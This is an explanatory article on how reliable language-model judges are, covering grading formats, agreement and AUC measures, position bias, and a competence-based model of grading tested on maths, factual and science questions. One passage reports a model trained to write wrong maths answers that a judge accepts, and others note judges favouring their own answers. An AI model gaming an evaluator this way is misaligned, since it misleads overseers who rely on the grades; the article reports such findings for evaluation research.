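# How reliable language-model judges are when they cannot work out the correct answer themselves

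## How a language model grades answers and how its grading is scored

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to a written prompt. Their developers need to know how good the replies are, but many replies can't be checked mechanically. For example, a short program can compare a multiple-choice answer with an answer key, but it can't tell whether an essay on monetary policy is accurate. Human readers can, but they are slow and expensive, so since 2023 researchers have given much of this work to other language models. A model that grades answers is called a judge, and the model whose answers it grades is called the candidate model.

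A judge is the same kind of system as the candidate model, and it often isn't given the right answer. Its verdict on whether an answer is correct is then useful only if it can solve the problem itself or check the answer some other way. How often it can do so has to be measured, and the measurements are easy to misread.

### What a judge receives and returns

A language-model judge gets all its information about a particular case from its prompt. According to *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), the prompt gives the type of grading, the criteria and the answer or answers to grade, and may include reference material. The judge returns a verdict, often with an explanation and sometimes with suggestions for improvement.

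In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompt the model to act as an impartial judge and consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The prompt then gives the user's question, followed by the two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie, in a fixed format that a program can read.

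Single grading puts one answer in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10, while other designs ask only whether the answer is correct. With many models, single grading takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. But absolute scores may miss small differences between answers, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes. Single grading and pairwise comparison can also give conflicting results. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then choose the second when it sees them side by side.

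The rest of the prompt matters more than the format. Some prompts include a reference answer, which the judge is meant to use as the standard for grading. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gave judges trivia questions with the accepted short answers and asked for a one-word verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) uses nearly the same setup. The judge then has to decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, which is far easier than knowing the answer. Even so, Thakur and colleagues found that many judges sometimes failed when the candidate's answer matched the reference word for word.

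Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that a judge grading without a reference answer must supply the standard itself. Some designs give the judge partial guidance, such as a rubric, which is a written list of points to check one by one. Zheng and colleagues instead had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then put its solution in the prompt as the reference answer. Such a reference can be wrong if the model cannot solve the problem, but on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, the number of times GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

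### Uses

Researchers use language-model judges most visibly in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. *CodeHOI* (2026), a benchmark for computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects, has a judge compare systems in pairs and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Judges also score a model's answers during training, which pushes the model towards answers that score well. Reward models, which are trained on preference data to give answers numerical scores, serve the same purpose. After training, a system can generate several answers to one question and use a judge to pick which one to keep.

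Errors matter more in some of these uses than in others. A benchmark averages over many verdicts, so a judge that is uniformly too strict can still put the candidate models in the right order. In a study by Thakur and colleagues, the verdicts of Mistral 7B, a small model, matched human ones only moderately, but its ranking of nine candidate models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98. When a judge picks one answer out of several, its errors don't average out, and the user gets a wrong answer whenever the judge prefers one.

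### Origin of the practice

Several groups tried model-based grading in early 2023, and Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of it. They built two sources of human judgments. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers to these questions. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

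On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures did much to gain acceptance for language-model judges, but they exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts, compared with 33% for random voting. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two candidate models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

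The same paper named the main faults: position bias (favouring an answer for its place in the prompt), verbosity bias (favouring the longer answer) and a possible tendency of judges to favour their own answers. It also reported that GPT-4 could misjudge answers to elementary problems that it solved when asked separately.

### Three standards for a right verdict

An accuracy figure for a judge presupposes some standard of a right verdict, and researchers use at least three.

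The strictest standard for scoring a judge is an answer key. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used this standard in *JudgeBench*, where each pair has one answer that passes an objective check and one that fails it. A second standard is expert opinion, as on MT-Bench. The third is the preference of ordinary users, as on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 matched 87% of the non-tied votes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats Arena votes as the truth and counts a judge's departures from them as errors.

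On hard questions, a judge's agreement with people can differ from its agreement with an answer key. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers short of time will favour an answer that sounds plausible or is simply longer, so a judge can match the crowd closely and still be wrong about the facts. Questions of taste have no answer key, so a judge can only be scored against people's preferences. High agreement with people on chat questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will grade answers to physics problems.

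Labels can also come from both people and language models. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) combined existing human annotations with answers that a language model had deliberately made worse. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* counted a verdict as right whenever at least 90% of the 60 judge designs under test agreed on it, and had people decide only the rest. A mistake shared by nearly all the designs would therefore be counted as right.

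A judge can also be scored without a standard, by measuring only its consistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) checks whether a judge keeps its preference when the order of the answers changes, and how many of its preferences would have to change to form a coherent ranking. Failing such a test is much more informative than passing it, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

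### Measures for single grading

Raw agreement is the simplest measure and flatters judges when most answers are good. Suppose a judge and an expert grade the same 200 answers, each accepts 160 of them (80%), and they give the same verdict on 170 (85%). Two graders who accepted 80% of answers without reading them would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, and so agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that expected agreement and divides by the room that remains:

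kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

If each grader had accepted only half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The correction for chance depends on how often each grader gives each verdict, and *JudgeProfile* (2026) computes it this way.

The gap between raw and corrected figures is large in practice. Thakur and colleagues used Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but which they prefer on theoretical grounds. The judge Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time, but its Scott's pi was 59, where 100 is perfect agreement. Even judges with raw agreement above 90% sometimes gave a model they were grading an overall score more than ten points away from the human one.

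Neither measure shows whether a judge's errors come from rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones. For that, researchers use the true positive rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A judge that accepts 90 of 100 correct answers and 40 of 100 wrong ones has rates of 0.9 and 0.4 and an accuracy of 75%. A judge that accepted every answer would have both rates at 1, and on a set where 80% of the answers are correct, its accuracy would be 80% even though it did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

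Discriminability, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores give no information about which answers are correct. For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues give AUC as (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2. The judge in the example has an AUC of (1 + 0.9 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.75. Accepting every answer doesn't help a judge on this measure, because its AUC is then 0.5 whatever the mix of correct and wrong answers.

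AUC also has a weakness, which Chen and colleagues describe too. A judge can get a high AUC just by telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose an easy question has nine correct answers and one wrong one, and a hard question has one correct answer and nine wrong ones. A judge that accepts every answer to the easy question and rejects every answer to the hard one has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Its AUC is 0.9, although it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one on either question. Comparing answers only with other answers to the same question fixes this and lowers the judge's AUC to 0.5.

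### Scoring pairs, and what counts as chance

Because the order of two answers can affect the verdict, researchers commonly have the judge compare each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) averages the two results. A stricter rule gives credit only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. The resulting score is called order-consistent accuracy, or just consistent accuracy in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

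The choice of rule changes what a judge with no knowledge would score:

| How the judge guesses | Right in both orders | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses once and sticks to that answer | 50% | 50% |

The strict rule gives credit only when a judge picks the correct answer in both orders, so a judge that guesses at random each time must guess right twice. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in exactly one order for every pair and never earns credit. *JudgeSense* (2026) scores each order as a separate item, so the same judge gets 50% there. A judge whose guess depends on the content, perhaps because it favors the more formal answer, makes the same choice in both orders and needs to guess right only once. Reward models belong in this last group. They score each answer alone,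 so order cannot affect them, and one that could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones would still get about 50% under the strict rule.

Tan and colleagues also give credit when the judge picks the right answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. Under that rule, a judge choosing at random among the three verdicts would score 33%. The chance level depends on how often a particular judge declares a win, a loss or a tie, as *mimeo* (2026) notes of agreement between the two orders.

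Language-model judges sometimes choose an answer by its position rather than its content. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed three judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers of equal quality, with each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position both times on 58 pairs and the same answer on only two. Qwen2.5-14B split almost evenly, with 32 pairs decided by position and 27 by content. Stronger models are steadier, but in *CodeHOI* reversing the order still changed between 11.7% and 20% of the preferences of four recent judges. A judge can also change its verdict when it is shown the identical prompt again, so not every reversal is position bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) therefore treats each verdict as a random draw and measures how often repeated verdicts disagree.

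A judge with an order-consistent accuracy below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing. If ties are not allowed, a judge that changes its choice when the two answers are swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its average accuracy over both orders therefore equals its order-consistent accuracy plus half the share of pairs on which it changes its choice. For example, a judge with an order-consistent accuracy of 40% that changes its choice on half of the pairs has an average accuracy of 65%, and it is right on 80% of the pairs where it keeps the same choice. In Tan and colleagues' tests, an early judge called PandaLM had an order-consistent accuracy of 13%, which they describe as far below the random baseline. A judge would get the same score if it chose by position on 74% of pairs and, on the rest, chose the same answer in both orders but was right only half the time.

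Scores slightly above 50% are just as hard to interpret on their own. The best judge that Xu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1, reached an order-consistent accuracy of 55.3%. A judge that reversed its verdict on 40% of pairs and was right on 92% of the others would get about that score, and so would one that never reversed its verdict and was right on 55% of all pairs.

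## A mathematical model of grading without an answer key

Chen and colleagues propose a model in which a judge with no reference answer solves the problem itself, perhaps without writing anything down, and accepts the candidate's answer if the two answers match. The model includes a short formula for how well the judge grades, based on how often it can solve the problems.

### The assumptions

Each question has k possible answers, and exactly one of them is correct. A four-option multiple-choice question has k = 4, and free text counts as the limit in which k is very large. The model makes three assumptions:

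- The judge reaches its own answer independently of the candidate's, and this answer is correct with probability c, the judge's competence.
- When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have chosen any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
- The judge gives the candidate's answer a score of 1 if it matches its own and 0 if it doesn't.

Similar models of human respondents are decades old. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) modeled informants answering an anthropologist who doesn't know the right answers. Each informant knows an answer with some probability and otherwise guesses, with every option equally likely. If several informants answer separately, the anthropologist can use their agreement to estimate how much each one knows and which answers are probably right.

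Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with one correct answer, graded without a rubric or outside evidence. They don't claim that checking an answer is always as hard as finding it. A judge can sometimes spot an error easily from wrong units or one bad step in a proof, and in such cases the model underestimates the judge's reliability. The model doesn't apply to essays or matters of taste, which have no single correct answer and no natural value of k.

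The independence assumption can also fail because a judge may not work out its own answer unless the prompt requires it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a judge on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, written by a model trained to produce answers the judge would accept. The judge accepted 72% of them when told to recompute the solution while seeing the candidate's answer, and about 1% when it had to write down its own answer first.

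### From competence to AUC

Suppose the candidate's answer is correct. The judge accepts it exactly when its own answer is also correct, which happens with probability c. Now suppose the candidate's answer is wrong. The judge accepts it only if it has made the same mistake. It is wrong with probability 1 − c, and its error falls on this particular wrong answer one time in k − 1. Therefore

true positive rate = c

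false positive rate = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

For yes-or-no verdicts, AUC is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2, which gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

A judge with a competence c of 0.6 on four-option questions accepts 60% of correct answers and 0.4 / 3, or 13%, of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.73. In free text, two independent mistakes almost never match, so the false positive rate is close to zero and the AUC is about (1 + c) / 2, which is 0.8 for the same competence. On true-or-false questions, a competence of 0.6 gives an AUC of only 0.6.

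The AUC differs because a competence of 0.6 includes lucky guesses, which are more common when there are fewer options. If the judge knows a share D of the answers and guesses the rest, as in the model of Romney and colleagues, then c = D + (1 − D) / k. Substituting this into the formula gives AUC = (1 + D) / 2, whatever the number of options. A judge that gets 60% of questions right knows 20% of the answers if the questions are true-or-false, and 47% if they have four options.

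When answers are free text, a judge should reject more correct answers as questions get harder, but it should not accept more wrong ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found this pattern in 15 models that checked answers in three domains. The models accepted correct answers more often on easier problems, but how often they rejected wrong answers did not vary systematically with difficulty.

AUC is also the judge's accuracy when it compares one right and one wrong answer and breaks ties at random. The judge works out its own answer and picks whichever of the two matches it. With c = 0.6 and k = 4, its answer matches the right one 60% of the time and the wrong one 13% of the time. In the other 27% of cases it matches neither, so the judge guesses, which adds 13 points for a total accuracy of 73%. In free text the same judge would be right on 80% of pairs, even though it can't solve 40%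 of the questions.

### Shared errors and noise

Two models with similar training data may be drawn to the same wrong answer. Let r be the probability that the judge has made the same mistake as the candidate when the candidate's answer is wrong. The false positive rate is then r, and

AUC = (1 + c − r) / 2

If the judge's errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, r is (1 − c) / (k − 1) and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For the judge with a competence of 0.6 on four-option questions, this gives an r of 0.13 and an AUC of 0.73. If r is 0.3, the AUC falls to 0.65. In the worst case, the judge repeats the candidate's mistake whenever the judge is wrong, so r is 0.4 and the AUC is 0.6.

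Random noise in the scores also lowers AUC, pulling it towards 0.5 but not past it. If noise reverses one in ten of the comparisons in which the two scores differ, an AUC of 0.73 becomes 0.69. Since shared errors and noise both lower AUC, Chen and colleagues treat their formula as giving the maximum AUC for a given competence.

### Why competence above 1/k is necessary but not sufficient

When c equals 1/k, the judge does no better than guessing and the formula gives an AUC of 0.5. With shared errors, the AUC is above 0.5 only if c is greater than r, meaning that the judge finds the right answer more often than it repeats the candidate's mistake. If r is at least as high as it would be with evenly spread errors, c must also be above 1/k.

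But a judge with competence above 1/k can still grade worse than chance. For example, on a four-option question with one very tempting wrong option, a judge might pick the right answer 35% of the time and the tempting one 45% of the time. If the candidate's wrong answers are all the tempting option, the judge's AUC is (1 + 0.35 − 0.45) / 2 = 0.45, although its competence is well above the 25% expected from guessing. This can't happen on a question that the judge gets right more than half the time, because r is never greater than 1 − c.

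The threshold is of little use for free text. With very many possible answers, 1/k is close to zero, so a judge that can solve even a few of the questions meets the threshold. Whether the judge's AUC is high enough to be useful then depends on how large c is and how often the judge shares the candidate's misconceptions.

### Easy and hard questions

Pooling answers to easy and hard questions makes a judge that detects only difficulty look better than it is. It has the same effect, though smaller, on a judge that compares answers.

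Suppose half of a set of free-text questions are easy and half are hard. The candidate and the judge each answer 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly. The judge's average competence is 0.6, so the formula gives an AUC of 0.8. But three quarters of the candidate's correct answers are to easy questions, which the judge is also more likely to get right. Across all the questions, the judge therefore accepts 75% of the correct answers, and its AUC is 0.875.

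Comparing answers only within each question removes this inflation and lowers the AUC to 0.74. This is even lower than the formula's 0.8 because hard questions supply more pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so they have more weight in the average. Questions the candidate always gets right or always gets wrong supply no such pairs and don't affect the average.

The gap also appears outside judging. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how certain a model is of each word fragment as it writes, which other researchers use as a sign that an answer is correct. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions, computing certainty in four ways. In every case, certainty was on average better at showing which questions a model tends to get right than at picking out the correct answers to a given question. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was almost useless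 for picking out correct answers.

### Tests on mathematics, factual questions and science

Chen and colleagues collected their data while running SkillOpt (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a program that improves a language model's performance by rewriting its instructions. These instructions are a short document of procedures and rules that the model receives with each task. A second model studies the first model's successes and failures and proposes edits. The program keeps an edited version only if the first model scores strictly higher with it on a separate set of questions.

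That score normally comes from an answer key. Chen and colleagues based the decision on the key alone and had a judge score the same answers, because the judge's errors would otherwise have changed the answers it graded later.

The candidate model was Claude Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, and the main judge was the larger Claude Sonnet. There were 210 answers to five-option questions in research mathematics, 360 free-text answers to factual questions, and 198 answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In an early version, the judge received only the letter of the chosen option, without its text, so it graded at chance. In the final version, it received the text of the option and the candidate's reasoning.

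To measure competence, the researchers had each judge answer the questions itself. They counted a question as unsolved if the judge reached its length limit before answering.

| Questions | Judge | k | Competence | Ceiling | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 5 | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 (within question) |
| Factual | Sonnet | free text | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 (within question) |
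| Factual | Haiku | free text | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 (within question) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 4 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 4 | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

On research mathematics, Sonnet answered questions little better than by guessing and graded answers no better than a coin toss. On factual questions, it solved more than half and graded usably well. Its pooled AUC there was 0.855, which fell by 0.12 to about 0.735 when answers were compared only within the same question. The judge therefore failed on mathematics, a subject usually considered easy to grade objectively.

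The failure reflects this judge's ability more than the difficulty of the subject. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions, and by September 2026 models had solved all but one. That result pools several models and many attempts, so it overstates what any single judge would get right, but it shows that models can now solve research-level problems. A larger model is also not always more competent. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) gave one small programming task to two Claude models. The smaller model solved it in all three attempts, while the larger solved it once.

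Haiku's result on factual questions suggests how much shared errors can reduce grading accuracy. Haiku solved more of these questions than Sonnet but graded answers to them less accurately, and the answers it graded were its own. If shared errors explain the whole shortfall from the ceiling, r is 0.365. Haiku's overall error rate was 0.367, so it would have repeated the candidate's mistake almost every time it was wrong. The same calculation for Sonnet gives an r of about 0.10. Noise and the extra weight on hard questions may account for part of both figures.

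### The violation on GPQA

Haiku's AUC on GPQA was 0.10 above the ceiling. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The candidate answered each GPQA question only once, so right and wrong answers to the same question could not be compared, and differences in difficulty between questions may have inflated the pooled AUC. Haiku may also be better at grading answers than at solving the questions, because the candidate's reasoning helps it towards the answer.

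Question difficulty can't explain much of the excess if the judge grades by matching answers. The candidate got 71% of the four-option GPQA questions right, so by the paper's formula the inflation from difficulty is at most about 0.03. It could be larger if the judge also gave extra credit to any answer on a question that looked easy.

The second explanation therefore has to account for more of the difference. Chen and his co-authors suggest that a competence of 0.66 while grading would raise the ceiling above the measured AUC, but their formula gives a ceiling of only 0.77 at that competence. For the ceiling to reach the measured AUC, Haiku would need a competence of about 0.69, compared with 0.54 when it solved the questions unaided.

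Staying below the ceiling is a weak test, since a judge that scored at random would pass it. The ceilings also use average competence, while the within-question AUC gives more weight to some questions than others. The near-chance result on mathematics is better evidence for the model, because the model predicted it and a judge with some other way of checking answers could have scored higher. But that result comes from only 210 answers, too few to reliably distinguish 0.489 from the ceiling of 0.542.

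### Measuring competence

The model's usefulness depends on how accurate the estimate of c is, and published benchmark scores tend to be too high. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA was 84.0% when the researchers counted only the questions it finished, but 62.6% when they counted unfinished questions as unsolved. Judges tend to run out of space on questions they can't solve, so leaving those questions out overstates their ability.

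A judge may also have seen a public benchmark's questions and answers during training. Chen and colleagues therefore tested Sonnet on hard physics, chemistry and biology questions from SuperGPQA, a newer and larger benchmark, where it scored 54.7%. Part of this further drop may come from differences between the two benchmarks. If 0.547 is the right value for Sonnet's competence on GPQA, the ceiling falls to 0.70 and Sonnet's measured AUC of 0.735 exceeds it too.

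The formula can also be inverted to estimate competence from a measured AUC. For Sonnet on GPQA, this gives 0.602, close to the direct measurements. For Haiku, it gives 0.691, but Haiku scored only 0.353 on the SuperGPQA questions. These results are too far apart to give a usable estimate of Haiku's competence.

### Four other judges

The researchers repeated the test with four judges from other developers. They hadn't kept the individual scores, so they could report only pooled AUCs. Each cell below gives competence, then AUC.

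| Questions | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen-7B | MiMo-7B | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 14%, 0.45 | 21%, 0.32 | 11%, 0.57 | 8%, 0.31 |
| Factual | 35%, 0.75 | 33%, 0.77 | 42%, 0.67 | 80%, 0.80 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37%, 0.48 | 26%, 0.55 | 42%, 0.47 | 73%, 0.76 |

All four judges again graded factual answers much better than mathematical ones. V4-flash is the most informative case because its competence varied so much between subjects. It graded well on the two sets where it could solve most questions and badly on mathematics, where its measured competence was 8%. Its true competence in mathematics may be higher, because it failed to finish 75% of the questions.

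Two of the mathematics results are far from 0.5, although Chen and colleagues describe the results as near random. An AUC of 0.31 means that V4-flash would rate the wrong answer higher than the right one in 69% of pairs, counting each tie as half. Evenly spread errors can't produce an AUC that low. The judge would have to make the same mistakes as the candidate often, or favor some feature that the wrong answers have in common.

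The GPQA row shows that the threshold isn't enough. DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B solved 37% and 42% of the questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, yet neither could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Four of the twelve AUCs also exceed the ceiling. Two of these, for DeepSeek-8B and Qwen-7B, are on factual questions, and differences in difficulty could explain both. In the main tests, these differences raised the pooled AUC on factual questions by 0.12 to 0.19, and subtracting even 0.12 would bring both judges below their ceilings. Differences in difficulty don't explain MiMo-7B's AUC of 0.57 on mathematics, because the main tests found no such inflation there. That result may be due to chance.

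### Letting the judge decide

In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues let a judge decide which edits SkillOpt kept. They compared the judge with the answer key and with a program that accepted edits at random. A judge passed their screen if its within-question AUC was reliably above 0.5, so the experiment tested AUC directly rather than the competence threshold.

On mathematics, the judge had an AUC of 0.425 and failed the screen. It accepted half of the edits that made performance worse. The candidate model ended with a score of 0.238, compared with 0.350 under random acceptance and 0.363 under the answer key. The judge did worse than random acceptance, as one would expect if it tends to rate wrong answers above correct ones. But even the answer key barely beat random acceptance, so good decisions could have improved the score only slightly.

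On factual questions, one judge passed the screen with an AUC of 0.735 and another failed with 0.620. The judge that passed never accepted a harmful edit but rejected 44% of the helpful ones, while the judge that failed accepted a third of the harmful edits and rejected a third of the helpful ones. The screen separated the judges by the kind of mistake they made, but the judge that failed had the higher final score, 0.842 compared with 0.825. Both scores were below the 0.875 from random acceptance and the 0.908 from the answer key.

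The researchers ran each condition three times on factual questions and only twice on mathematics. On factual questions, the results for the judge that passed overlapped with those for random acceptance, so the difference may be noise. On mathematics, the failing judge's two runs ended at 0.225 and 0.250, both below the two runs with random acceptance, which ended at 0.325 and 0.375.

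## Grading accuracy on questions the judge answers wrongly

A judge's average competence doesn't show which of its verdicts to trust. A judge that solves 60% of a set of questions might grade those well and the rest no better than chance, or it might grade all of them moderately well. To find out, researchers have the judge answer every question itself, then score its verdicts separately on the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

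### Finance questions with expert grades

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) sorted verdicts this way for five judges. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions for the paper, each with a worked answer, and spent about an hour on each. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000 total $21,000, or $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in the first financial year, so the expense for that year is $7,875.

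The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. If any part of an answer was wrong, the whole answer counted as wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. If a judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places, the researchers counted the result as a tie. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the judges agreed with the experts. For pairs like these, if there are no ties, a kappa of 0 means the judge is right half the time, and a kappa of 0.5 means it is right 75% of the time.

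Each judge graded the pairs with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference:

| Judge | Could answer: none | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Could not: none | Could not: own | Could not: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
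| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. Phi-4 graded no better than chance on the questions it got wrong. In single grading, GPT-4o's kappa was also lower on the questions it got wrong, at 0.16 compared with 0.46, although the 0.16 has a margin of error of 0.14.

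Questions that a judge gets wrong tend to be hard, and they might be difficult to grade for reasons other than the judge not knowing the answer. When GPT-4o graded the same pairs with and without human-written references, the references raised its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it couldn't answer, which makes those other reasons a less likely explanation.

Part of the gap may come from judges favoring their own answers. The judges were also candidates, so some pairs include the judge's own answer, which is incorrect on every question the judge got wrong. Favoring its own answer would therefore lower a judge's accuracy on these questions and raise it on the others. The sorting of questions by whether the judge got them right is also rough, because it depends on a single attempt at each question.

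A good reference can matter more than the size of the judge. With human-written references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 on the questions it couldn't answer, twice GPT-4o's score without references on the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer. Krumdick and his co-authors also tried simpler methods, such as counting the words an answer shares with the human-written one. Even the weakest judge beat all of them when given human references, but without references some judges did no better than word counting.

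### Correct, wrong and irrelevant references

Krumdick and colleagues compared human-written references with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked, on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Averaged over the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with the human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers. The margins of error overlap, so a correct reference may be equally useful whether a person or a model wrote it. Using model answers would then save work, since checking an answer usually takes less time than writing one. But the test leaves out the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, where there would be no correct model answer to use.

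With no reference, kappa on the same questions was 0.46. A reference taken from a different question made little difference, at 0.50. When people edited the correct references to reach a wrong result in the same style, kappa fell to 0.21, so a slightly wrong reference can make grading less reliable than no reference. The judges rejected many correct answers for not matching the edited reference.

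Faulty references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and his co-authors found faults in 15 of the 40. Some had the wrong result, and others reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had found that references written by GPT-4 sharply reduced its grading errors, but they tested only ten questions.

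Judges sometimes overruled a wrong reference and graded by the true answer instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 13 judges by replacing true references with false ones. The judges were supposed to follow the reference, so an answer that matched the false one counted as correct. On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the reference. With more plausible false references, its accuracy was 77.1%. Asking it to reason step by step made it overrule the random references even more often.

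GPT-5 followed the references far more closely, and its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A judge that does this is better when the references are reliable, but worse when they contain mistakes it could have caught.

Although judges can overrule false references, they followed true ones that contradicted their own mistakes about as well as references that repeated those mistakes. In another test, Lee and his co-authors took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and had it grade against the true reference, then against its own wrong answer. Its accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, which fits the large gains from human references on the finance questions.

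Judges can reject correct answers when the reference is correct but incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges graded 624 answers to factual questions against references. They wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references omitted other correct answers. For 26 factually correct answers that the references omitted, the judges' average scores were about 0.3 when they saw only the references, and between 0.65 and 0.78 when they also had facts from a search.

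References are even less useful for grading summaries. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge given a good reference summary but not the original article scored 0.552, while a judge given neither scored 0.565. The reference summary contains only one acceptable selection of the article's facts, so the first judge marked true sentences as unsupported when they reported other facts from the article.

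### A weaker link in single grading

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Do Before You Judge* that a model's ability to answer a question has little to do with its ability to grade answers to it. They tested 11 judges on 21 tasks. Fourteen were subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, three were school mathematics, and four used chatbot conversations. In those last four, the question was which of two replies people had preferred, so the judge was grading another model's verdict rather than an ordinary answer.

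Three weaker models supplied the answers. The judges graded each answer individually, without a reference answer, and were prompted to solve each question before giving a verdict.

At first the results look like those on the finance questions. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 0.89 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.33 on the rest. All 11 judges had gaps of between 0.32 and 0.56. But F1 is a poor measure for this comparison. It combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, with recall, which is the true positive rate:

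F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision, and therefore F1, depends on what share of the answers are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, whatever the question. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, it accepts 72 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, and its F1 is 0.90. If only 20 are correct, it accepts 18 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, and its F1 falls to 0.51, even though it is just as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

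Questions that the judge gets right are usually easier, so the candidates get more of them right too. This alone can produce a large gap in F1. A judge that accepted every answer would score 0.89 where 80% of answers are correct and 0.33 where 20% are, which are also Llama 405B's scores. The actual shares in Lin's two groups may differ, but the example shows that such a gap isn't evidence that competence matters.

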